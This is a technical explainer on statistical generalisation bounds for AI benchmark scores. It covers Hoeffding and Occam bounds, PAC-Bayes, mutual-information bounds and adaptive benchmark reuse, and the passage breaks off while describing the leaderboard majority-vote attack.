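# Generalisation bounds and held-out results in AI capability evaluations

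## What a held-out pass rate says about unseen tasks

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The evaluator runs the model on a benchmark (a collection of questions or tasks, called items), scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reports the share of passes. A model that solves 350 of 500 programming items has a measured pass rate of 70%. Most readers take the 70% as a forecast of how often the model will solve programming tasks that nobody has yet tried it on. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how wrong such a forecast can be.

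Statistical theory treats the evaluation items as a random sample from a task population, which is a probability distribution over tasks. The held-out pass rate is used to forecast the population pass rate, which nobody can observe directly. The population pass rate is the probability that the model passes a new task drawn from that distribution. The generalisation gap is the measured pass rate minus the population pass rate, so a model with a measured rate of 70% and a population rate of 64% has a gap of 6 points. In *Generalization Bounds*, Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) define the same quantity using errors rather than passes. They write that a bound on the gap certifies good performance on new data, provided that its assumptions hold.

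Random sampling means that every item comes from the same distribution and that no draw affects another. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give the example of repeatedly picking a voter uniformly at random from all eligible voters in the United States. They note that many populations, such as spoken English sentences, are hard to sample this way. Benchmark tasks are too, because people write or collect them, usually without a list of all possible tasks to draw from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore asks evaluators to suppose that the questions came from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This assumption makes the mathematics possible but doesn't specify which tasks the population contains.

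An evaluator can also report only how the model did on the items tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on this fixed set benchmark accuracy, and performance across the wider universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of physics, chemistry and biology questions.

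To avoid overestimating how well a model will do on unseen tasks, machine learning developers normally split their data into a training set and a test set. "Anything goes on the training set", as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* puts it, and developers use the test set to rank the finished models. Strictly, a held-out set consists of items that nobody used to train or choose the model.

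### The guarantee for a model fixed in advance

Suppose that a developer finishes a model and an evaluator then draws n items at random. The model has some population pass rate p, so each item is in effect the toss of a coin that lands on "pass" with probability p. The measured pass rate is the average of n independent tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963, limits how far such an average can stray: the probability that it differs from p by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability equal to a chosen failure rate δ and solving for t gives the usual form. With confidence 1 − δ,

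|measured pass rate − population pass rate| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, which gives a margin of 6.1 percentage points for 500 items and 1.9 for 5,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% on 500 items widens it only from 6.1 points to 7.3. If evaluators repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples of items, a 95% interval would contain the population pass rate in at least 95% of the repetitions.

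The table applies the formula to benchmarks whose sizes come from *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) and Miller. It treats each benchmark as a random sample, though none strictly is one. The last two columns give the lower limit on the population pass rate for a model that passes every item.

| Benchmark | Items | Margin at 95% (Hoeffding) | Lower limit after a perfect score (Hoeffding) | Lower limit after a perfect score (exact binomial) |
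|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15 | 35.1 points | 64.9% | 78.2% |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 75 | 15.7 points | 84.3% | 95.2% |
| FrontierMath (expert-written mathematics) | about 300 | 7.8 points | 92.2% | 98.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 500 | 6.1 points | 93.9% | 99.3% |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 5,000 | 1.9 points | 98.1% | 99.9% |

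On very small benchmarks, Hoeffding's inequality can give a vacuous bound, one that is true but rules out nothing of interest. If a model passes 3 of 15 items, its measured pass rate is 20%, and the inequality gives a lower bound of minus 15% on its population pass rate.

The two right-hand columns differ because Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin at every pass rate, wide enough to cover the worst case. On 500 items, a model's results vary between samples with a standard deviation of 2.2 points if its population pass rate is 50%, but only 0.4 points if it is 99%. An exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, avoids the approximation. It contains the values of p for which the observed number of passes would not be very unlikely. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the example of a weather predictor that errs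 on 38 of 100 days. At 90% confidence, the square-root formula gives a true error rate between 26% and 50%, and the exact calculation gives 30% to 47%. The exact interval's advantage grows as errors become rarer.

Many evaluators use a third method, which treats the average as normally distributed and estimates its spread from the data. This method fails badly at the extremes. After a perfect score, for example, the estimated spread is zero, so the interval contains only 100%, even if the benchmark has just 20 items. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations, drawing the true pass rates evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 items, they found that the method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time on average. They recommend the Wilson interval, a better approximation for pass/fail data, or a Bayesian interval, and regard the exact interval as safe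 but unnecessarily wide.

Margins of this size matter for rankings. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analyses a public leaderboard of several models. It finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Hoeffding's formula does not include the model's number of parameters, training data or training method, because the argument uses only the fact that a fixed model passes a random item with some fixed probability. The guarantee is therefore the same for a lookup table and a language model with a trillion parameters. Langford states his version for every classifier and every distribution, and describes it as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier before a verifier draws the examples. For present-day systems, the commitment has to cover everything that affects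 the score, including the prompt and any tools the model may call. The guarantee also depends on independent sampling, which Langford identifies as the one assumption in his theory that nobody can verify.

Test items may not be independent of one another. Reading tests often include many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several of them together. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while accounting for the shared passages gave 1.34. Ordinary statistical methods can correct for this by treating the passages, rather than the questions, as the independent draws.

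A language model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Averaging several attempts per item reduces this noise, but not the variation due to which items were sampled. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, making four attempts per item instead of one halves the variance of the score, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

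### When the items and the model depend on each other

The coin-toss argument does not hold if information passes between the items and the model before the evaluator computes the score. This can happen through training or through the choice of model or items.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, as when the training text includes a web page with the answers to an examination. A model that has memorised the answers to all 500 items in a test scores 100% and may fail every fresh task. Hoeffding's inequality does not rule this out, because it applies only if the model is fixed before the items are drawn, and this model was trained on them. One defence is to keep the items secret. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that withholds its test data from developers for this reason, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation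 Program* reported. The main evidence of how far contamination has inflated real scores comes from experiments that compare results on old and fresh items.

A model can also depend on items it never saw if their scores guided the choice of model. Suppose 100 models each have a population pass rate of 50%, and their successes are unrelated to one another. The best of them will typically score 55% or 56% on 500 items, so a developer who publishes that score overstates the model's pass rate by 5 or 6 points through chance alone. The error can grow with adaptive reuse, which means choosing later models based on earlier scores on the same items. For example, a developer sees 61%, rewrites the prompt, sees 63%, keeps the change and tries another. Hardt and Recht describe this as a closed feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set. Before *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and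 Holdout Reuse* (2015), the only approach known to be safe was to collect a new held-out set each time a choice depended on earlier results.

A model can also influence which items a benchmark contains. Suppose a benchmark's builders want hard questions, so they test their candidates on an existing model and discard every question it passes. If the model passes 60% of the candidates, its measured pass rate on the finished benchmark is 0%, a generalisation gap of minus 60 points. This gap arises without anyone training on the benchmark, and the developer may never have heard of it. The score still doesn't measure how often the model passes tasks like the original candidates.

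These cases call for information-based bounds, which allow a limited amount of information to pass from the held-out items to the chosen model and widen the margin accordingly. Some bounds measure that information by description length, the number of bits needed to specify the model under a code fixed before anyone saw the items. Others use mutual information. If the model was fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality is sufficient.

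### A sound sample from the wrong population

Distribution shift is a difference between the task population that the evaluator sampled and the one that the claim is about. It can occur even when the sampling and the independence are both faultless. Hardt and Recht describe an example from the history of MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. In the original data, the training digits came from about two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. The makers of MNIST later mixed the two sources. An evaluator who draws 5,000 employees' digits at random learns a fixed classifier's pass rate on employees' handwriting to within 1.9 points. The calculation implies nothing about students' handwriting, and another 50,000 digits from employees would not help.

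Dependence and shift therefore need different remedies. Fresh items from the same population remove dependence, provided that the items don't influence the model and the model's results don't influence which items are selected. Addressing shift requires sampling from the population that the claim concerns, or giving an argument that connects the two populations. The two problems are easy to confuse. When a model does worse on newly written items than on old ones, it may have benefited from exposure to the old ones, or the new ones may be harder.

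### Measuring information

Some generalisation bounds get looser with more information, which is measured in bits or nats. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Theorists who work with natural logarithms use nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity before its value is known. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is the sum of the terms −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. If a model passes an item half the time, the result has an entropy of 1 bit. If the model passes it 99% of the time, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, because the result is almost certain. A score on 500 items can take only 501 values, so its entropy is at most about 9 bits, whereas the full list of passes and failures can have an entropy of up to 500 bits.

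Relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two pass rates q and p, it equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), in nats. Langford uses it to bound the chance that a test overstates a model's pass rate. If the population pass rate is p, the probability of scoring q or better on n items, where q is above p, is at most e^(−n × relative entropy). On 100 items, a model with a true rate of 50% scores 60% or more with probability at most 13%. A model with a true rate of 89% scores 99% or more with probability at most 0.03%, although the overstatement is also ten points. Intervals can therefore be much tighter near the ends of the scale.

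Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the answer to a multiple-choice item is equally likely to be any of four letters, its entropy is 2 bits, and a hint that eliminates two of the letters has 1 bit of mutual information with the answer. Mutual information is also the relative entropy between the joint distribution of two quantities and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero exactly when they are independent. Hellström and colleagues explain its place in the theory by describing a learning algorithm as a communication channel that takes in data and outputs a model. A developer who sees only whether a new model beat the old one on a secret benchmark receives at most 1 bit of information about the items.

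## How limited information limits the gap

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover a model that the developer picked after seeing scores on the items. The simplest way to extend it to this case is to count the models the developer could have picked.

### Counting the possible models

Suppose that a developer writes down a code before anyone sees the items, giving each candidate model its own string of k bits. Only 2^k such strings exist, so at most 2^k models have a k-bit description. A bound follows in three steps:

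1. Take any one of these models. By Hoeffding's inequality, its measured pass rate differs from its population pass rate by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²).
2. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related. This rule is called the union bound. It follows that the probability of any of the 2^k models straying by t or more is at most 2^k · 2·exp(−2nt²).
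3. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin.

With confidence 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

|measured pass rate − population pass rate| ≤ √( (k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

Theorists call this an Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. The limit holds for all the models at once, so it holds for whichever one the developer picks, however closely they studied the items first. When k = 0, the code contains a single model, and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's. The table gives the margin in percentage points at 95% confidence.

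| Bits (k) | Models covered | 75 items | 500 items | 5,000 items | 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 17.1 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 26.6 | 10.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 69.8 | 27.0 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | over 100 (vacuous) | 83.5 | 26.4 | 8.3 |

The first few bits widen the margin only slightly, because the confidence term ln(2/δ) already contributes about 5.3 bits. On 500 items, choosing freely among 1,024 models (10 bits) widens the margin from 6 points to 10.

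The formula can also be solved for the number of bits that a benchmark can absorb at a tolerance of t, which is (2nt² − ln(2/δ)) / ln 2. With 500 items and a tolerance of 10 points, this is about 9 bits, enough to choose among about 550 models. At a tolerance of 5 points, the benchmark can absorb none, because 500 items are too few to measure even a fixed model that closely. Each further bit takes about 35 more items at a tolerance of 10 points, and about 3,500 more at a tolerance of 1 point.

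*A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) applies a bound of this kind to models with d parameters of b bits each, which take b × d bits to describe. A language model with 4 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 64 billion bits. A margin of 10 points would require about 2.2 trillion items, and even a margin just under 100 points would require 22 billion.

That calculation covers every setting of the parameters, which may be necessary if the developer trained the model on the items. Held-out items are much easier to handle, because the code can depend on anything except the items. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a model on other data, then uses the held-out scores to choose one. A code that numbers the versions needs 10 bits, regardless of how many parameters they have. But the code must cover every model the developer might have ended up with,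 including any they would have built only if earlier scores had been different. That set can be very large if the developer reuses the items adaptively.

### From code lengths to priors

The descriptions can differ in length. If no description is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over all models is at most 1. Assigning each model a failure probability of δ × 2^(−length) therefore keeps the total at or below δ. The formula for each model's margin is then the same as before, with that model's description length in place of k.

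For example, a developer who expects one of 1,024 candidates to win could give that favourite a 1-bit description and the others 11 bits each. The developer has to choose the favourite before seeing the items. On 500 items, the margin is 6.6 points if the favourite wins and 10.6 if another model does, compared with 10.3 for every model under the equal code.

McAllester writes the same idea with a prior, which gives each model h a weight P(h). The weights add up to at most 1. A model with a description of k bits has weight 2^(−k), so ln(1/P(h)) replaces k ln 2. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) uses a universal prior, in which each model's weight depends on the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Under this prior, a model with billions of parameters can have a short description if its parameters follow a pattern. Guarantees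 computed for real language models rely on this kind of compression.

McAllester's bound is tighter than the square-root formula when errors are rare. If a developer picks one of 1,024 models and that model passes all 500 items, its population error rate is at most 4.0% under McAllester's bound, with 95% confidence. The square-root formula gives 10.3%.

Specifying a real-valued parameter exactly would take infinitely many bits, so a model with such parameters may have no finite description length. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by considering a model drawn at random from a range of similar models. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard notion of successful learning. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces the approach to work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson and credits McAllester with the first such bounds.

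In this setting, the developer uses the data to choose a probability distribution over models, called the posterior, and then draws a model from it. The relative entropy between the posterior and the prior measures how much information this choice takes from the items. Suppose the prior spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 models. A posterior concentrated on one of them takes 10 bits, but a posterior spread evenly over the best 512 takes only 1 bit. A developer who doesn't insist on the best model therefore needs less information from the items. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) points out that an Occam bound is the special case in which the posterior puts all its weight on a single model.

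One widely used version, due to Olivier Catoni, is stated in terms of error rates. With confidence 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

average population error ≤ average measured error + λ × (relative entropy + ln(1/δ)) + 1/(8nλ).

Both averages are over models drawn from the posterior, and λ is a positive number that the developer fixes in advance. The proof also has three steps:

1. For any one model, let g be its population error minus its measured error. A lemma of Hoeffding's shows that exp(g/λ), averaged over random draws of the items, is at most exp(1/(8nλ²)).
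2. The same limit applies after averaging over the prior, because the prior's weights don't depend on the items. An average that is small over all draws can rarely be large in one draw. With confidence 1 − δ, the prior's average of exp(g/λ) for the actual items is therefore at most 1/δ times the limit.
3. A general inequality, known as change of measure, converts averages over the prior into averages over the posterior. The posterior's average of g/λ is at most the relative entropy plus the logarithm of the prior's average of exp(g/λ). Substituting the limit from step 2 and multiplying by λ gives the bound.

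*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 500 items and two models. One makes no errors on the items and the other gets half of them wrong. The prior gives them equal weight, and λ is 0.01. The best posterior puts nearly all its weight on the model with no errors, so its relative entropy from the prior is about 1 bit. The bound then limits the average population error to 6.2% with 95% confidence. If the prior had instead put all its weight on a single model with a measured error of 10%, the relative entropy would be zero but the bound would be 15.5%.

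Step 2 of the proof requires the prior to be independent of the items. If a developer could choose the prior after seeing the items, they could put all its weight on a model that had memorised the 500 answers. The relative entropy would then be zero, and the formula would give a lower bound of about 94% on the population pass rate of a model that might fail every new task. The prior doesn't have to be a good guess, though. McAllester assumes no relationship between the prior and the population, so a poor prior loosens the bound but doesn't make it false.

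Researchers often split their data to build a good prior. They train on one part, centre the prior on the result, and compute the bound on the other part. The bound is valid because the prior is independent of the second part. But Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that the resulting guarantees are usually close to those from training on the first part and using the second as an ordinary test set. They call the procedure "an unduly complex way to get test bounds". They also prove that, for a wide range of PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how much weight the prior gives to models at each measured error rate, so a strong guarantee is possible only if the prior already gave enough weight to models with low measured error.

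### The information in a choice

An Occam bound adds the same penalty for picking one of 20 models whether the choice was close or obvious. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2016) measure how much the choice depended on luck. One of their examples is a researcher who measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene that correlates best with weight change. The correlation tends to be smaller in a repeat study, an effect known as the winner's curse. A developer who publishes the best of many benchmark scores faces the same problem.

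In their set-up, a developer tests m models on the same n items and picks one. The bias is the average amount by which the chosen model's measured pass rate exceeds its population pass rate, if the whole procedure were repeated with fresh items. Russo and Zou prove that

bias ≤ σ √(2I/n),

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the full list of scores. The quantity σ describes how widely the result on a single item can vary, and for pass/fail items it can be set to 1/2. The bound then becomes √(I/(2n)), which is the Occam margin with mutual information in place of description length and no term for confidence.

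The proof uses the change-of-measure inequality again:

1. Consider only the repetitions in which the developer picks a particular model. Its scores in those repetitions tend to be higher than usual. Let D be the relative entropy between its scores in those repetitions and its scores in general. Change of measure gives, for any positive number s, an average excess of at most D/s + sσ²/(2n). The best choice of s makes this σ√(2D/n).
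2. Average the result over the models, weighting each by how often the developer picks it. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the bias is at most σ√(2/n × the average of D).
3. The average of D is at most the mutual information between the choice and the scores, which gives the bound.

Suppose a developer tests 20 models on 500 items and publishes the best score. Each model has a population pass rate of 60%, and their errors are independent. Each score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points across samples, and the highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score is about 4.1 points too high on average. The developer is choosing among 20 options, so the mutual information is at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and the bound is 5.5 points.

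The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of models. The last column gives the Occam margin, which is wider because it applies to a single run with 95% confidence rather than to the average over many runs.

| Models tested | Average inflation of the best score | Russo–Zou bound on the average | Occam margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 2.6 points | 6.6 points |
| 20 | 4.1 points | 5.5 points | 8.2 points |
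| 100 | 5.5 points | 6.8 points | 9.1 points |
| 1,000 | 7.1 points | 8.3 points | 10.3 points |

Russo and Zou show that, for normally distributed scores, the bound becomes nearly exact as the number of models grows. They also consider picking at random from the top few results. If the developer does this with the top 5 of the 20 models, the mutual information falls to ln 4, or 1.4 nats, the bound to 3.7 points, and the actual inflation to about 2.7 points.

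If one model is far better than the rest, luck has almost no effect on which model the developer picks. Suppose one of the 20 models has a population pass rate of 75% and the others stay at 60%. The developer will pick the better model in almost every repetition, so both the mutual information and the bias are close to zero. The Occam margin is still 8.2 points, because it depends only on the number of candidates.

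The bias can also be small for reasons that mutual information doesn't capture. Models built from the same base often pass and fail the same items. If the 20 scores have a correlation of 0.75, the average inflation falls by half, to about 2 points. But each model is still equally likely to get the highest score, so the mutual information stays near 3 nats and the bound near 5.5 points.

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) extends the result from a choice among finitely many models to any learning algorithm. The average generalisation gap is at most σ√(2I/n) in either direction, where I is here the mutual information between the training data and the finished model.

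Their proof compares two situations. In one, the algorithm produces a model from a dataset and the evaluator scores it on that same dataset. In the other, the evaluator scores the model on an independent dataset of the same size, where its average score equals its population pass rate. The generalisation gap is the difference between the average scores in the two situations. The situations differ only in whether the model depends on the dataset used to score it, and mutual information measures the strength of that dependence.

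The theorem applies to any procedure that turns items into a model, including training on leaked test items or rewriting a prompt in response to scores. If a procedure can produce only k different models, the mutual information is at most ln k, however complicated the procedure is. Counting the possible models therefore gives an upper limit without estimating the mutual information.

### Conditional mutual information

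Bounds based on mutual information can greatly exaggerate the effect of memorisation. Suppose the text of one item in a 500-item test contains 1,000 bits of information, and a model memorises that item but learns nothing about the others. This can change the measured pass rate by at most 0.2 points. Yet the mutual information between the items and the model is 1,000 bits, so Xu and Raginsky's bound on the gap is 83 points.

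With continuous data, the mutual information can even be infinite. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) gives the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution by averaging n measurements. The average generalises well, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But its mutual information with the data is infinite, because it is an exact function of the data and an exact real number contains infinitely many bits.

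Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, solve this problem by measuring how well someone could recognise the training items, rather than how well they could reconstruct them. Their definition uses an imaginary experiment:

1. Draw 2n items from the population and arrange them in n pairs.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which item goes into the training set. The other item, called a ghost sample, is left out.
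3. Train the model on the n selected items.
4. Show an observer all 2n items and the finished model. The conditional mutual information is the amount that the model reveals about the coin tosses.

Each toss carries 1 bit, so the conditional mutual information can't exceed n bits. A model that memorises one item and learns nothing about the others has a conditional mutual information of 1 bit, however long the item is. The value is zero if the model doesn't depend on the training items.

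For scores between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the average generalisation gap is at most √(2 × CMI / n), where CMI is the conditional mutual information in nats. In the example of the single memorised item, the bound is 5.3 points instead of 83. For the same amount of information, this bound is twice as large as Xu and Raginsky's, but conditional mutual information is never larger than ordinary mutual information and is often far smaller. The bound is below 100 points when the conditional mutual information is less than about 0.72 bits per item.

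Conditional mutual information also connects this theory to older ones. For example, if a model depends on only k of its n training items, the conditional mutual information is at most k ln(2n) nats. Steinke and Zakynthinou obtain similar limits from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single item strongly affects the output.

### Averages and individual models

A buyer or regulator usually wants to know about one particular model. Hellström and colleagues distinguish three types of guarantee:

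- An average bound limits the mean gap over many repetitions of the whole procedure, with new items each time. The bounds of Russo and Zou, Xu and Raginsky, and Steinke and Zakynthinou are of this type.
- A PAC-Bayes bound holds with high confidence for the items actually drawn, but averages over the models that the developer might draw from the posterior.
- A single-draw bound holds with high confidence for one set of items and one model. Hellström and colleagues suggest that this type is arguably the most relevant in practice. The Occam bound gives this kind of assurance.

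A small average gap can hide serious failures. Steinke and Zakynthinou consider an algorithm that usually outputs a fixed model but occasionally outputs one that has completely overfitted. Suppose this happens in one release out of 20, and the overfitted model scores 100% on the benchmark but fails every new task. The average gap is 5 points, so a bound on it might be small and still correct, even though the gap in the overfitted release is 100 points.

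Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out, so a small average doesn't by itself mean that individual gaps are small. Both pairs of researchers therefore prove further results about the size of the gap regardless of direction. Converting these into a statement about a single model is expensive. To keep the gap below α with a failure probability of β, Xu and Raginsky's theorem requires

n = (8σ²/α²) × (I/β + ln(2/β)).

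Dividing the information by β greatly increases the number of items required. For the best of 20 models, with a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 12,700 items, while the Occam bound requires 335 for the same guarantee. The mutual information has to be below about a quarter of a bit for the requirement to stay within twice the number the same theorem gives for a model chosen independently of the items. Steinke and Zakynthinou regard this weakness as inherent in their framework, since mutual information is an average and isn't very sensitive to rare failures.

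The information is also hard to estimate when the procedure is too complicated for simple counting. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) notes that each observation of a trained model requires a complete training run, and that the number of observations needed grows steeply with the number of parameters. It also cites McAllester and Stratos (2020), who showed that estimates from finite data have serious statistical limitations when the true value is large, such as hundreds of bits.

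Conditional mutual information has the advantage of involving only coin tosses, but computing it requires a second set of items as the ghost samples. Nadjahi and colleagues point out that an evaluator with a second set could use that set to measure the model's performance on new items directly.

Their own solution is to restrict training to a randomly chosen subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full model. This reduces the information and makes it easier to estimate, and they obtain non-vacuous bounds for several neural networks. They acknowledge that these bounds are still looser than those from some other methods, particularly ones that use additional data.

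### Where the bounds fail for gradient descent

A bound can be useless even when the mutual information is known exactly. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) shows this for gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that most reduces its loss, a numerical measure of error, on the training data.

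The researchers study a class of simple problems in which gradient descent is known to generalise, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. One of their examples works as follows:

1. Each data point is a list of 2n² numbers, all of them 0 except for a single 1 in a random position.
2. The model is also a list of 2n² numbers. Its loss on a data point is minus the number that it has in the position of the 1.
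3. Training on n data points raises the model's numbers at the positions it has seen to about 1/√n and leaves the rest at 0.
4. With n training points and n ghost samples, the chance that all the positions are different is about 37%, even when n is large. In that case, anyone can identify every training point by checking whether the model has a non-zero number at its position.

With 10,000 training points, the model's loss is about −0.01 on the points it has seen and almost exactly 0 on new ones. The gap is therefore only about 0.01, on a scale where losses run from −1 to 1. But whenever the positions are all different, the model reveals all 10,000 coin tosses. The conditional mutual information grows in proportion to n, so the bound does not shrink as the developer collects more data. Each training point has a small but detectable effect on the model, and mutual information reflects that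 the effect is detectable regardless of how small it is.

A common remedy is to analyse a slightly different algorithm, which adds random noise to the final parameters to hide such traces. Haghifam and colleagues present a second construction and show that this remedy fails on it. Too little noise leaves the training data identifiable, and enough noise to hide it changes the model's performance too much for a useful comparison with the original. They also prove that two PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same construction.

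The bounds remain true despite these results, which concern worst-case problems with continuous losses and rely on constructions that need many more parameters than data points. The bounds do better for pass/fail classification. Haghifam and colleagues describe earlier work in which conditional mutual information gives the best possible rates for some standard problems where the learner can fit the data perfectly. A model with a large information value may therefore still generalise well, even though the theorem can't guarantee it.

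Other theories can succeed on the same problems. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) compares information-based bounds with uniform stability, which measures how much the loss changes when one training item is replaced. In the example above, replacing one item barely changes the loss, so a stability argument shows that the gap is small.

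### Attempts to repair the bounds

Bu and colleagues use the mutual information between the model and each item separately, instead of between the model and the whole dataset. Their bound is the average of σ√(2Iᵢ) over the items, where Iᵢ is the mutual information between the model and item i. It is never worse than Xu and Raginsky's bound. For a mean estimated from 500 measurements of a single quantity, the mutual information between the estimate and the whole dataset is infinite, but it is only about 0.001 nats for each measurement.

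The improvement applies only to the average gap. In *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*, Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022) construct an algorithm whose output reveals nothing about any single training item but a great deal about the set as a whole. In terms of pass rates, the resulting model almost always passes either every training item or none, depending on a property of the whole set. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the model's population pass rate is near 50%. The positive and negative gaps cancel, so the average gap is zero, but the gap in any one run is at least 25 percentage points with probability at least one half.

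No bound based only on the information about single items can detect this, because that information is zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that this rules out per-item versions of PAC-Bayes bounds, single-draw bounds and bounds on the squared gap. Using the information about pairs of items makes such bounds possible again, though the pairwise PAC-Bayes and single-draw bounds they derive aren't high-probability bounds.

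Another repair addresses information that a model contains but that does not affect its behaviour. If a developer stored a copy of the test items in an unused part of a model's parameters, the mutual information would rise sharply, but every answer would stay the same. Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore propose evaluated conditional mutual information, which measures only the information about the coin tosses contained in the losses on the 2n items. For a benchmark, this would be the information in the list of passes and failures about which items were in the training set.

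Haghifam and colleagues show that both the evaluated version and a per-item version of conditional mutual information fail on the gradient descent example. The losses identify the training points because they are zero for new points and slightly below zero for points the model has seen. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023) introduces further bounds based on losses and reports that they also fail on this example. It suggests that the difficulty may lie in mutual information itself, and that new information measures alone may not easily overcome it.

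Chained bounds are the exception among existing information-based methods, according to the same work. These bounds replace the exact model with a series of increasingly precise approximations and measure the information in each. Steinke and Zakynthinou explain that this can give tighter bounds but requires analysing the geometry of the possible models.

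## Reusing a benchmark: worst-case theory and attacks

Keeping a benchmark's items secret stops developers from training on them, but the scores still leak information about the items. One score on 500 items carries at most about 9 bits, and a developer who requests hundreds of scores can accumulate far more.

Theorists call the study of this problem adaptive data analysis. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describes an extreme case in which an evaluator reports the exact average of any quantity between 0 and 1. An analyst could ask for the average of a quantity designed to encode the whole dataset in the average's later decimal places, then ask for the average of a second quantity that equals 1 for those data points and 0 for everything else. The second average would be 1 on the sample and close to 0 in the population. Pass rates have too few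 digits for this attack, so leaking information through them takes more submissions.

### Why adaptive choices cost more

If a developer lists k models before the evaluator draws n items, the Occam bound limits the largest error among the models' scores to √(log k / n), up to a constant factor. For 1,000 models and 50,000 items, the margin is 1.0 point at 95% confidence.

If the developer chooses each model after seeing the previous scores, the list of possible models is much longer. Hardt and Recht count them by drawing a tree. The first model doesn't depend on the items. Its score can take n + 1 values, and each value may lead the developer to a different second model, which again has n + 1 possible scores. After k rounds the tree contains roughly (n + 1)^k models. The tree depends on the developer's strategy but not on the items, so the Occam bound covers every model in it.

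The resulting error is at most of order √(k log(n + 1) / n), which contains k where the bound for a fixed list contains log k. In the example of 1,000 models and 50,000 items, describing a path through the tree takes about 15,600 bits, and the margin grows from 1.0 point for the fixed list to 33 points.

### The majority-vote attack

An upper limit on the error doesn't show that anyone can cause an error that large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give an attack that comes close. They had in mind competitions such as those on the website Kaggle, where participants submit answers to a list of questions and a public leaderboard shows their accuracy on some of them. For yes/no questions, the attack works as follows:

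1. Fill in k answer sheets by tossing a coin for every item.
2. Submit them all, and keep those that score at least 50%.
3. Fill in a final sheet by giving, for each item, the majority answer among the sheets kept.

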